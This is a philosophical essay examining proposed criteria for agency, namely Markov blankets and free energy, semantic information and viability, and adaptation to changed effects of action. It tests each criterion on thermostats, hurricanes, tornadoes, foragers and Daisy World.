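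Critics have replied that cells continually rebuild their membranes too. As it crawls, the slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its whole membrane in an estimated 4 to 10 minutes. At that rate, the membrane changes its material several times faster than the eyewall does. Any rule that excludes the storm because the particles in its blanket change would therefore exclude the cell too.

Friston could say that a blanket consists of roles rather than particles. The membrane is then whatever separates the cell's chemistry from the water outside, even as its molecules are replaced. That seems the right way to defend the claim that a cell has a blanket, but it supports the same claim about a flame, because the temperature at a given height in a steady flame can serve as a variable whichever molecules are there. The same is true of the wind in a hurricane's eyewall at a given distance from the centre.

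The critics also use the example to argue that a cell's boundary depends on the cell's activity. When two pendulums on a beam run down, the beam remains and can connect them again, but when a cell's processes stop, its boundary soon disappears. In this respect, cells are more like flames than pendulums. A Markov blanket doesn't capture this similarity because it describes how a structure limits processes, but not how the structure depends on them. By this comparison, a hurricane is also more like a cell than a thermostat is, which makes it harder to exclude both hurricanes and thermostats at once.

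### Changing the coupling

Friston's supporters have proposed several ways to use Markov blankets to separate agents from other things. Van Es and Kirchhoff describe one, from earlier work by Kirchhoff and others, that distinguishes mere from adaptive active inference. "Active inference" is the theory's name for perception and action treated as a single process that lowers free energy. Pebbles and coupled pendulums show the mere kind, while living things show the adaptive kind because they can change how they are coupled to their surroundings when something threatens to push their vital variables out of bounds. For example, a bacterium that swims away from a toxin changes what will reach its surface next.

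An ordinary thermostat changes the room's temperature but not the rule that links that temperature to the heater, so it shows only mere active inference. A thermostat that learned when the house was empty and rewrote its own schedule would be harder to rule out as an agent, unless we also require that the variables at risk be the thermostat's own.

Whether a hurricane changes its coupling to its surroundings depends on what counts as a change. A strengthening storm draws more heat from the same sea, so we could describe it as adjusting its own supply. More plausibly, the coupling is the rule that links wind to heat intake, which stays fixed while the wind varies. But the chemistry that steers a bacterium also follows fixed laws. The distinction between changing the rule and varying under it is well motivated, since regulating exchanges with the world is a large part of what organisms do,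 but applying it requires deciding which changes count as changes to the rule. A tornado has an even weaker claim to regulating anything, because its supply of rotation depends on the parent storm.

Another proposal is to measure how widely a system's internal states range, an idea van Es and Kirchhoff take from a 2019 manuscript by Friston. A pebble's internal states hardly vary, which makes it "inert" in the manuscript's sense. Van Es and Kirchhoff object that this is a difference of degree. The states of a long enough shingle beach, with countless pebbles each warming and shifting differently, might range as widely as a bacterium's. A hurricane's would surely range more widely than a thermostat's, and perhaps more widely than the bacterium's too.

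### Strange particles

The 2022 paper by Friston and colleagues draws the lines differently. It calls anything with internal states and a blanket a particle, provided that the internal states can stand for beliefs about the outside, and distinguishes several kinds:

- An inert particle has no active states. We could never tell from outside whether it was inferring anything, and the interior of a black hole is the suggested example.
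- An active particle has some active states.
- A conservative particle is an active particle whose own states are practically free of random noise, so that it responds predictably to its surroundings. Most large objects arguably qualify.
- A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states do not directly influence its internal states. Its internal states can register what it does only through the sensory consequences.

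Only strange particles can be read as inferring their own actions, and Friston and his co-authors attribute apparent agency only to them. In their example, a fish appears to an observer to be hunting for food. On their reading, the fish's internal states encode a belief that the water carries the fish to food, and the fish's movements make that belief come true.

Pebbles have active states under van Es and Kirchhoff's partition, so the distinction between inert and active particles excludes none of the systems considered here. The paper itself compares conservative particles to a thermostat. It allows a thermostat only a "weak sort of sentient behaviour", because the device has a single way to act on its surroundings and represent them. Here "sentient" means responsive in a way that we can describe as inference, not capable of feeling. The paper also says that a particle needs more internal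 states than there are external states that matter to it. This requirement counts against the thermostat, but a hurricane has many internal states.

The condition for strangeness does exclude the hurricane. In the nested-shell version, the active shell touches the air inside it and pushes on it directly. No part of the storm acts outward without also acting inward, and the same holds for the tornado and the pebble. This reason is structural, covers many cases and has some independent support. Friston and colleagues connect it with neurophysiology, where the brain keeps a record of its commands that is distinct from the movements.

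A thermostat's heater affects the controller only by warming the air, which warms the sensor, as the definition requires. A simple controller still fails, because its one bit can't distinguish a room at 40°F from one at 60°F and so can't represent the right belief about each. A controller that kept a complete log of its readings could meet this condition too, but a log doesn't seem enough to make a thermostat an agent. Adding a wire that reported the heater's state to the controller would disqualify the thermostat again, even though the controller would then have better information about its own actions.

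The definition may also exclude too much. The filaments under a cell's membrane presumably affect the chemistry inside the cell directly. If so, the cell, which is the theory's standard example of a living particle, does not count as strange.

In one of Friston and colleagues' illustrative simulations, a viewer with three hypotheses about a picture (an upright, inverted or rotated face) makes eight eye movements, each to a place where looking should reduce its uncertainty. This resembles agency much more than a thermostat's switching does. But the simulation produces this behaviour by scoring possible movements in advance for what they are expected to reveal. The behaviour wouldn't arise just because action has no influence on the inside. The definitions also don't require a strange particle to look far ahead, and Friston and colleagues deliberately leave the time scale vague. The simulated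 viewer may seem like an agent more because it looks ahead than because it is strange.

### Adding self-maintenance

Van Es and Kirchhoff answer the pebble worry by adding a requirement from outside the theory. The system must be a network of processes that enable one another and would each run down without that help. In a cell, for example, metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane makes metabolism possible. For the pebble, they list the river's flow, the hard stones the pebble hits, its transport downstream and its abrasion. Flow enables transport and transport enables abrasion, but abrasion enables none of the others, so there is no loop.

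The thermostat fails this test because its sensor and controller last whether or not the heater runs. The hurricane seems to pass, since its winds, evaporation, condensation and low pressure each die away without the others. The tornado is a less clear case because so much of what sustains it comes from the parent storm. Whether a storm maintains itself in the same sense as a cell depends on what closure of constraints requires.

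Van Es and Kirchhoff also try to express this requirement in terms of blankets, and they acknowledge the limits of their attempt. They give each process its own blanket and put a larger one around the network. But a shingle beach also fits this description, because each pebble has a blanket and so does the whole beach. They can represent two processes as statistically coupled, but coupled processes may disrupt each other as easily as they help. And if each process depends on its enablers staying within expected bounds, the failure of one should bring down all the rest, whereas real organisms often have alternative routes. So the requirement may well exclude pebbles and thermostats, but the Markov blanket contributes little to that result.

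### A tool or a boundary

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that this is a general pattern. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a property of variables in a statistical model, which researchers can use to work out which variables they can ignore. Bruineberg and colleagues call these Pearl blankets. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings. They think that much of the literature treats Pearl blankets as if they were Friston blankets, and so mistakes a feature of the model for a feature of the world. Pearl blankets are uncontroversial but don't settle where a mind or an organism ends. Friston blankets might settle it, but only with extra assumptions about what the world is like, and the answer then comes from those assumptions.

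A forecaster might model a hurricane using sea temperature, wind and central pressure. If the sea affects the pressure only through the wind, the wind may be a Markov blanket between them. A finer model of the same storm, with moisture and radiation included, may have no such blanket. If having a blanket made the storm an agent, whether it was one would depend on the forecaster's choice of model.

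A defender could answer that some models are better than others, and that the blankets in the best model are real. Friston and colleagues suggest comparing models against records of a system and its surroundings to see how the two are coupled. Whether a blanket exists would then be partly an empirical question, though someone would still have to choose which variables to record. Their cautious "looks as if" also fits the weaker reading, in which blankets are tools for describing systems. But on that reading, we can't use the theory to discover which systems are agents.

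### How often the conditions hold

Even mathematically, the step from a Markov blanket to inference requires conditions that few systems may meet. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) checked these conditions in nearly the simplest systems that could meet them, where every influence is weak and proportional to its cause and random noise acts on each variable. They found that a system can lack a Markov blanket even when its inside and outside affect each other only through sensory and active states.

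Suppose the air at a thermostat's sensor is at 68°F and the heater is off. If the controller's memory shows that the air was much colder an hour ago, the walls are probably still cold. The memory therefore provides information about the walls that the present state of the blanket does not, because the same air affected both. In weakly coupled systems, this extra information is small. If the walls and the memory each respond to the air at a fifth of the rate at which they settle by themselves, with equal noise in all three, the correlation that remains between them given the blanket's present state is about 0.01. Doubling both influences raises it to about 0.04.

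The version of the theory that Aguilera and colleagues examined has a second, more restrictive condition. Part of a system's motion can circulate among its states without making them any more or less probable, as water circles in a basin. The condition requires that no such circulation link the external, sensory, active and internal states. In the weakly coupled systems they studied, this generally means that each influence between groups of states must have an equal influence in return. A thermostat lacks this balance because the room warms the sensor while the sensor barely warms the room. An animal lacks it too, because its senses and muscles work largely in one direction. The condition would therefore exclude the thermostat whether or not it has goals.

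Aguilera and colleagues' last objection would hold even if both conditions were met. The theory describes the average direction a system moves across all the occasions when its blanket is in a given state. On any particular occasion, the system may move in a different direction, depending on its history. In one of their examples, a two-variable system spirals in towards a resting point, while the average flow for a given blanket state points away from it.

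Biehl and others had already pointed out that the causal arrangement and the statistical blanket do not always occur together. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) accepted this in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*. They conceded that early versions of the theory had left an assumption unstated, and replied that the theory applies only where both are present. They also relaxed the condition on circulation, allowing it between internal and active states, as in the rhythms that drive breathing, and between external and sensory states. Aguilera and colleagues found similar problems with this version, and thought it unclear how the relaxed condition would still lead to lower free energy.

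The 2022 formulation by Friston and colleagues largely avoids the leak by replacing present states with whole histories. Given the full history of the air at the sensor and of the heater, the thermostat's memory adds no information about the walls, because it was computed from that history. The causal arrangement is then enough for a blanket if the noise on each part is independent, even when the system is not in a steady state. But this also makes blankets much easier to find. Wherever influences pass only between neighbours, the full history of a closed surface separates what is inside it from what is outside. This holds for a cell's membrane, a pebble's surface, and even an imaginary box drawn in the air beside a hurricane.

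## Information a system needs in order to persist

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines meaningful, or "semantic", information as the information about its environment that a system needs in order to go on existing. A bacterium needs information about where its food is, because it may starve if it loses track of it. A thermostat's switch carries information about the room, and the ice on a puddle carries information about the weather, but neither depends on this information to persist. To find a system's semantic information, we destroy correlations between the system and its environment and see whether the system becomes less able to persist.

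### Scrambling and viability

We start by dividing the world into a system X and an environment Y. We also choose a length of time τ and a probability distribution over the starting states of X and Y. Viability is the system's degree of existence at time τ, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure it by

V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is then in state x. This is the negative of the Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. V is zero if the state is certain, and falls by one bit whenever the number of equally likely states doubles. The reason for using entropy is that very few arrangements of an organism's parts keep it alive. By one estimate, only about one in 2^(46,000,000) arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms makes a living cell. If the bacterium could be in almost any arrangement, it is almost certainly dead.

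We then compare what happens with and without the correlations. Full scrambling replaces the starting distribution p(x₀, y₀) with p(x₀) × p(y₀), as if we had shuffled many copies of the system among their environments at random. The same systems and environments occur as often as before, but neither now reveals anything about the other. The value of the information is

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

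Information has positive value if it helps the system persist. It has negative value for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

Some of the information may make no difference to viability, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider partial scrambling. A function φ sorts the states of the environment into groups, and the system keeps only its information about which group the environment is in. The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information that we can keep without changing viability:

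S = min I_φ(X₀;Y₀), over every φ for which V_φ = V(actual).

In their simulated example, an agent stands in the middle of five places in a row. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent knows where it is, which gives the agent log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information. The agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it doesn't need to tell the three middle places apart. Merging them leaves 1.37 bits, which is the semantic information. Scrambling all the agent's information about the food's location lowers viability by 22.1 bits after five steps, because many agents go the wrong way, starve and enter a high-entropy state that represents death.

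The agent in this example has its information from the start, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert call it stored. Information that a system acquires on the way is observed, and they measure it by transfer entropy,

Σ I(Yₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ), summed over the time steps.

Each term is the information that the environment adds about the system's next state, which Krakauer and colleagues call environmental determination. To scramble this information fully, we keep the starting states but make the system respond at each step to a randomly drawn environment instead of the actual one. A bird that remembers where it hid food relies on stored information, while a bacterium that keeps measuring the direction of food relies on observed information.

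### Rocks, hurricanes and birds

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the test with three thought experiments. If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble to dust within a year. If we swap hurricanes between different parts of the summertime Caribbean, they still have warm sea below and cool air above, and they are in much the same condition an hour later. But if we move food-caching birds to random places in the forest, they can't find their caches and are more likely to die within a year. The value of information is therefore high for the birds and low for the rocks and hurricanes.

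They suggest defining an autonomous agent as a system with a lot of semantic information, which makes agency a matter of degree. One could then look for agents by searching for the boundaries and time scales that give the most semantic information. They leave this search, and the choice between ΔV, S and related measures, to future work. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, similarly suggest that a hurricane may sustain itself without semantic information, whereas organisms use information to stay alive.

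### A thermostat cut off from its room

Suppose we scramble the link between a room's temperature and its thermostat's switch. The room is sometimes too hot and sometimes too cold, but the thermostat still works. If 99 in 100 thermostats last the year with or without the link, and we measure viability by the chance of still working, ΔV is zero. In the earlier example with random temperatures, the environment provides 0.81 bits about the switch's next position at each reading, but the thermostat doesn't need this information to keep working. This reason for excluding the thermostat also excludes weathervanes and rain gauges, so it is not ad hoc.

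Entropy is a poor measure of a thermostat's viability. A working switch that is on half the time has one bit of entropy and a switch jammed in one position has none, so the jammed switch counts as more viable because its entropy is lower. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a low-entropy system may be outside its viable states or may not have kept its identity. They allow other measures, including the one used above for the thermostat, which is the probability of remaining within a specified set of viable states.

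The choice matters even more if we count the room as part of the system. Suppose a working thermostat keeps the room within two equally likely temperature steps, and scrambling the link between thermostat and room spreads the temperature evenly over 16. The temperature's entropy rises from one bit to four, so the link appears to add three bits of viability. The link is now inside the system, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest measuring such internal information separately, for example in homeostasis. But the room continues to exist whether it is warm or cold, so the thermostat fails the test only if viability means continued existence and not just order.

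Counting bits can also mislead, because the definition of S requires viability to stay exactly the same. A scrambled switch might click more often and wear out a few days sooner, so many of the bits it receives could count as semantic even though losing them hardly matters. ΔV is a better guide here because it would remain close to zero.

### Signals and supply in a storm

A hurricane gets its energy from its surroundings, so it is harder to scramble its information without also changing its energy supply. Suppose half the storms are over seas that can sustain winds of 40 metres per second, half are over seas that can sustain 60, and every storm has reached its maximum. A storm's wind speed then carries one bit of information about the sea below it. If we shuffle the storms among the seas, half of them have the wrong wind speed for their new sea and gradually strengthen or weaken. But all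 the winds stay between 40 and 60 metres per second, which is hurricane strength, so the lost bit has no survival value.

When viability is measured by entropy, the effect of scrambling changes over time. The storms have two possible winds at the start, up to four while the mismatched storms are adjusting, and two again at the end. Scrambling therefore lowers viability by up to one bit during the adjustment, but has no effect on it at the start or the end.

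This example keeps every storm over warm water. If we include cold seas and all the storms start over warm water, shuffling will move some of them over cold water, where they weaken and die. By the formal definition, a storm's location then carries valuable information. But we have also cut off the energy supply of the storms that died. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say they ignore the energetic effects of interventions and are unsure whether this is always justified. They suggest considering only interventions that scramble information without adding or removing much energy. This restriction is needed because otherwise we could mistake the effect of losing energy for the effect of losing information.

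If we scrambled a bird's memory of where it had cached food, but left the rest of the bird and the food intact, the bird would go hungry because it searched in the wrong places. A hurricane has no comparable record of where the warm water is, and is connected to warm water only by being over it.

Observed information has the same problem, because a storm responds to the sea by taking in heat. If it responded at each step to sea conditions drawn at random, its heat supply would be roughly an average over many seas, and a storm passing over cold water might last longer. Scrambling would help such a storm only by giving it extra heat, not by stopping it from misusing information.

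Some simulations come close to separating the correlation between wind and heat intake from the total heat supply. *Spontaneous Cyclogenesis without Radiative and Surface-Flux Feedbacks* (2020) describes experiments that replaced the heat flow at each point of the sea surface with the average over the whole area. The windiest places no longer drew the most heat, but the total supply was the same, and storms could still form. This result concerns how storms begin rather than how they persist. In *WISHE and tropical cyclone intensification*, Bryan, Emanuel and colleagues capped the wind's effect on heat intake, as Zhang and Emanuel did, and their storms reached a lower peak. That doesn't show that the link between wind and heat intake carried useful information, because the cap also reduced the heat supply.

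Montgomery, Persing and Smith (2015) argue in *Putting to rest WISHE-ful misconceptions for tropical cyclone intensification* that the feedback between wind and evaporation is not essential for intensification, though some minimal heat flow is needed to maintain the storm's convection. This fits the view that a hurricane needs energy more than information. But their experiments changed how the wind affects heat intake, which is not the same as changing the information the storm's state carries about the sea.

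We could imagine swapping tornadoes' parent storms while keeping each tornado beneath a rotating updraft. If half the storms were going to weaken within five minutes and kill the tornadoes beneath them, the swap would change which tornadoes died, but about half would still survive. Moving a tornado out from under the updraft would probably kill it, but through the loss of its supply of rotation rather than the loss of information. On this test, the case for calling a tornado an agent is no stronger than the case for a hurricane.

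### A forager with a noisy sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to a simulated forager. The forager moves over a square at constant speed, burns fuel at a constant rate and dies when the fuel runs out. Food appears at random places and later decays. The forager detects food within a distance R, heads towards it, and collects anything that comes within a shorter distance r. The forager's viability is its expected lifetime.

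Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding noise η to its sensor. Its heading could then be wrong by any angle up to 180η degrees on either side, with all errors in that range equally likely. Detecting a piece of food gives log₂(1/η) bits about its direction, which falls to zero when η is 1 and the heading is random. They tried 200 levels of noise and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each.

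Small errors do little harm because the forager only has to pass within r of the food. For food at the edge of its sensing range, the largest error that still lets it collect the food is the angle whose sine is r/R. This gives the threshold

η_c = arcsin(r/R) / π, or log₂(1/η_c) bits.

If r is half of R, the largest safe error is 30 degrees, η_c is one sixth and the threshold is 2.58 bits. Losing a bit above the threshold only makes the forager's paths slightly longer, but below it the forager begins to miss food and its lifetime drops sharply.

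Sowinski and colleagues also measured viability per bit, the slope of the graph of lifetime against information. The slope is small when the sensor is precise enough, peaks near the threshold, and is small again when the sensor is so noisy that one more bit hardly helps. The threshold depends on r and R but not on the forager's speed or fuel consumption. It also stayed the same when the forager used other search strategies, including a random walk.

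A forager may need no information at all if food is plentiful. With a completely random sensor, its expected lifetime is

(time its starting fuel would last) / (1 − v/v*),

where v is its speed and v* is the speed at which it would find enough food by chance to live indefinitely. At half of v*, it lives twice as long as its starting fuel would allow, and at nine tenths, ten times as long. The same forager with the same sensor could therefore count as an agent where food is scarce but not where it is abundant. It would be odd to say that an animal stops being an agent when it has plenty to eat. One could reply that the test should cover the whole range of surroundings an animal is likely to meet, but then the result depends on how we choose that range.

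Sowinski and colleagues remark that hurricanes and cells are both driven systems far from equilibrium, "but only cells are considered agents". They suggest that the threshold might help explain how agents arise, but they didn't apply the test to a hurricane. Their remark is therefore an intuition the theory should explain rather than a result that supports it.

### The choice of viability

One objection is that the observer decides what counts as viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that it is "exogenously determined by the scientist". The foraging paper and *The Physics of Life*, both co-authored by Kolchinsky, say instead that viability comes from the dynamics of the system and its environment. Both descriptions are partly right, since the dynamics determine how long a forager lives, but a scientist chose lifespan as the measure of viability.

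Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that a viability function must apply to any physical system, from a rock to a city, whereas a utility function usually suits only one situation. They add that a system must survive to achieve almost any other goal, and that researchers may eventually be able to derive viability objectively from the dynamics. These points make survival a less arbitrary choice than comfort or profit, but they don't determine which states count as survival. The jammed switch also shows that a measure can apply to every system and still give a bad answer.

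Some later work has moved away from survival as the criterion. Ruzzante, Del Moro and Magarini (2023), in *Synthetic Cells Extract Semantic Information From Their Environment*, simulated artificial cells that produce a drug when they detect a signal from cancer cells. Del Moro and Magarini (2024), in *Semantic Information as a Measure of Synthetic Cells’ Knowledge of the Environment*, treat a system's ability to keep functioning as a proxy for its existence. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) broadens the definition to include information that a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence". A thermostat easily passes a test based on this definition, because it needs information about the room to hold the temperature steady. This may not matter for designing drug delivery systems, but a test meant to exclude thermostats has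 to count only information that a system needs to maintain its existence.

A criterion based on continued existence fits some real agents badly. A Pacific salmon that returns to its home river spawns there and dies, so the information that guides it may shorten its life. That information would then have negative value, as it does for the bacterium that flees its food, even though the salmon is behaving normally for its species. Bartlett and colleagues include growth and replication among organisms' goals, and a broader viability function could count offspring. But the broader we make the function, the more we rely on our own judgement of what the system is trying to do.

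### A thermostat that needs a warm room

Suppose a thermostat contains a capsule of water that cracks if the room freezes, breaking the device. In a cold country, 99 in 100 of these thermostats might survive the winter with the link to the room intact, but only 40 with it scrambled. The information therefore has a large survival value, and the thermostat passes the test. A boiler that fires whenever its own pipes are close to freezing would pass for the same reason.

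The capsule changes which information is meaningful but not how the thermostat controls the room's temperature. To survive, the device now needs to distinguish a nearly freezing room from a warmer one. The difference between 18 and 20 degrees still does not affect its survival, although it may matter to the householder. Yet it is hard to believe that adding a fragile part could turn a thermostat into an agent.

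Kolchinsky and Wolpert can't object that the designer deliberately made the thermostat vulnerable, because they want a definition that depends only on how a system behaves in its environment. They reject evolutionary accounts of meaning partly because those depend on history. Under their definition, the same device would get the same score if it had come together by chance.

They could instead accept that the fragile thermostat has a small degree of agency, because it needs at most one bit per reading to tell whether the room is close to freezing. This fits their definition, but the gap between the thermostat and clearer cases may not be large, since the forager needs only 2.58 bits per detection when r is half of R.

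Daisy World is a model of a planet with black and white daisies. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet, and white ones reflect it and cool the planet. Both grow only within a limited range of temperatures, so the daisies depend on the temperature they regulate. *Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) adds random changes in the star's brightness and measures viability by the share of habitable land that the daisies cover. Viability rises sharply at about 2.5 and 3.5 bits of mutual information between the daisies and their environment, though these figures depend on how the data were grouped.

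The paper leaves out the scrambling step because it required too much computation, and so doesn't claim to have found a strict threshold. Without that step, we can't tell how much the correlations help the daisies thrive and how much the thriving daisies produce the correlations. Even if scrambling did kill the daisies, it would also break the fragile thermostat, so we would need another difference between them to count only the daisies as agents. One candidate is that daisies grow and replace themselves while the thermostat only avoids breaking, but that difference concerns how they maintain themselves, not the information they need.

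## Changing what one does when its effects change

The fragile thermostat needs information about the room to survive, but it would keep using that information in the same way even if its heater began to cool the room. A dog that had learned to switch on a heater would presumably stop switching it on once it made the dog colder. In some accounts, whether a system is an agent depends on whether it acts as it does because of the effects, and whether it would act differently if those effects changed.

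### Wiring and learning

In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (2004) distinguishes two kinds of causes of behaviour. A triggering cause is an event that is regularly followed by its effect. A structuring cause is an event that makes the triggering cause produce that effect.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction between triggering and structuring causes with a thermostat that turns on a heater when the temperature drops below 68°F. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. The thermostat turns on the heater because someone connected the two, and that person's act is the structuring cause.

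Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) uses this distinction to say what a belief is. An internal state indicates a condition if, given certain background facts, the state occurs only when the condition holds. In an old-fashioned thermostat, for example, the bend of the metal strip indicates the room's temperature. For Dretske, a state becomes a belief when it gains control of the system's behavior because of what it indicates. The strip controls the furnace because it indicates the temperature, but only through a manufacturer who knew this and made the strip part of the switch.

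An animal that learns can itself connect an internal state to a movement. Suppose a dog in a cold kennel finds a pedal that turns on a heater. Some state of its brain indicates that it is cold. When the dog presses the pedal in that state, it gets warmer, and after enough repetitions the state makes it press the pedal. Dretske identifies a basic desire for a result with the tendency to form such links when a movement brings about that result. In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), he made a condition of this kind part of what it is to be an agent, requiring that an agent's thinking explain its actions and not just that it think and act.

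A hurricane is further from meeting this condition than a thermostat is. Low pressure at the hurricane's centre indicates a warm core and strengthens the wind, but it would strengthen the wind regardless of what it indicated.

Ludwig objects that Dretske turns every explanation of an action into a claim about the past. If we became convinced that a man had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what he did by his reasons, although he had had almost no time to learn. Ludwig also points out that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may do nothing, insult you back or plot against you, depending on what else he believes and wants, so it is hard to say which movement the belief came to control. On Dretske's account, a state also acquires its content only once it already causes a movement, which is too late for the content to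 explain why the state causes that movement.

The last objection is mainly a problem for Dretske's larger aim of showing how reasons can explain behaviour when physical processes in the brain already fully explain our movements. Someone could give up that aim and still use learning as a test for agency. The five-minute-old man is a more serious problem for the test. He seems to be an agent because of what he would do from now on. If he found that a pedal made him colder, he would stop pressing it.

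### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule that maps its inputs to its actions, if its actions affected the world differently. This definition doesn't depend on the past. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Unlike the test of how well a goal compresses behaviour, this definition can handle a system with only two possible actions, because such a system can still switch between them.

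Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the ground. With probability p = 0.75 it goes the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

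whereas if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. The table shows what happens if we move the cheese or change the ice.

| p (goes the way it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The advantage of choosing right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). A mouse that wants cheese and knows p and q will therefore change its choice if either p or q crosses 0.5, but not if both do.

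To turn this into an experiment, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion: the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the others. The mechanism for the position is p, the mechanism for getting the cheese is q, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. If we put the mouse in the left square once, we intervene on an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. If we move the cheese on every trial, we intervene on a mechanism. We then wait until the mouse's habits have settled and check whether its decision rule has changed.

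A first algorithm uses such experiments to draw a causal graph. For each pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. In the mouse's case, arrows run to the decision rule from both p and q. The algorithm then marks an arrow as "terminal" if it passes two checks:

- The rule must still respond to the mechanism after we cut the links from that mechanism's variable to anything further on. The arrow from q passes, because getting the cheese leads to nothing else in the model. The arrow from p fails. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would ignore changes in the ice.
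- The rule must stop responding if the choice no longer affects anything. The arrow from q passes this check too, because a mouse whose choices made no difference would have no reason to change them when the cheese moved.

A second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to find agents. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow points to the variable's mechanism, and a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake, if a terminal arrow starts from that mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent. In a simple chain where X causes Y and Y causes Z, no mechanism responds to any other, so the procedure finds no agents. A third algorithm starts with a known set of decisions and utilities and derives the arrows that experiments should reveal.

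Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under several assumptions. They assume that agents always adopt the best policy for the situation the experimenter creates, and don't switch between equally good policies for no reason. They also assume that terminal arrows point only to the mechanisms of decisions. They therefore assume, without proving it, that no ordinary physical process could pass both checks, so we have to examine storms separately.

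### A heater that cools

Kenton and colleagues test whether a thermostat is an agent by imagining that its heater cools the room. Suppose the thermostat is set to 68°F and turns the heater on, as usual, when the room cools to 67°F. This makes the room colder, so the heater stays on and the room gets colder still. The feedback has changed from negative to positive, but the thermostat follows the same rule for when to switch the heater on, so it is not an agent. Its sensor registers the falling temperature the whole time, but nothing in the device can use that evidence to change the rule.

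If the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have wired the switch the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They suggest that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This fits Taylor's view that the thermostat's purpose belongs to people, but Kenton and colleagues test what those people would have built instead of appealing, as Taylor does, to what they want.

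This reply may count too many things as agents. If someone had picked the rock to block the pipe, the rock and that person together would also pass the test, because the person would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe. A knee-jerk reflex would be part of an agent if we counted evolution as its creation process. In each case, the creator does all the adapting. It seems more accurate to call the designer an agent and the thermostat a product of the designer's agency. The reply still identifies a real difference between thermostats and storms, since a thermostat has its rule because of the rule's effects.

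### Evaporation that drains a storm

*Discovering Agents* doesn't discuss storms, but we can apply the same test to them. Suppose evaporation took energy out of a hurricane instead of supplying it. In the formula for the storm's maximum wind speed v, v² is proportional to E, which measures how far the sea and the air are from equilibrium. Reversing the effect of evaporation amounts to making E negative, and no real wind speed has a negative square. Friction and evaporation would both slow the wind until the storm died.

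So the hurricane's behaviour would change at least as dramatically as the thermostat's. To see whether any rule inside it had changed, we have to check how each part responds to the others. Air would still flow towards low pressure and turn faster as it neared the centre. A warm core would still lower the pressure beneath it, and friction would still use up energy in proportion to the cube of the wind speed. The only rule to change would be the one we changed ourselves. Similarly, in Zhang and Emanuel's simulations, capping the wind's effect on heat intake weakened the storm but left the model's equations for the motion of the air unchanged.

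Researchers who study causation often assume that nature is modular, meaning that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Kenton and colleagues give the example of altitude and air temperature. Countries differ in altitude, but the same physical law relates altitude to temperature in all of them. An agent's decision rule is an exception, because it depends on the mechanisms that determine what the agent's actions achieve. As far as we can tell from its physics, the mechanisms that govern a hurricane's behavior don't depend on those that determine its effects.

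The process that creates hurricanes can't take the place of the thermostat's designer. A designer who knew about the reversed heater would build a different thermostat to do the same job. If evaporation weakened storms, hurricanes would not form, and the atmosphere would presumably settle into other patterns. One might say that the atmosphere had adapted, since these patterns could last under the new law, but hurricanes were not doing a job for the atmosphere, and it doesn't use the failure of one storm to change how it makes the next.

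A tornado gets its rotation from its parent storm, so the equivalent change would be to make faster spinning weaken the storm's updraft. The tornado would then cut off its own supply of rotation and dissipate sooner, but air would still speed up as it moved towards the axis, and drag at the ground would still slow it. Counting the parent storm as part of the system would not change this, because it only adds more air that follows the same laws. The thermostat is different because counting its designer as part of the system adds someone who would respond to the change.

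### Policies that no longer learn

The definition also excludes some systems that we might want to include. In reinforcement learning, a computer program improves its policy by trial and error, guided by a reward. Its developers may then freeze the policy and put it to use. Kenton and colleagues accept that the frozen policy is generally not an agent, because it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but they count the training process as one. So if we trained a program to drive a simulated car, the program would no longer be an agent in its own right once training ended, even though it kept driving in the same way.

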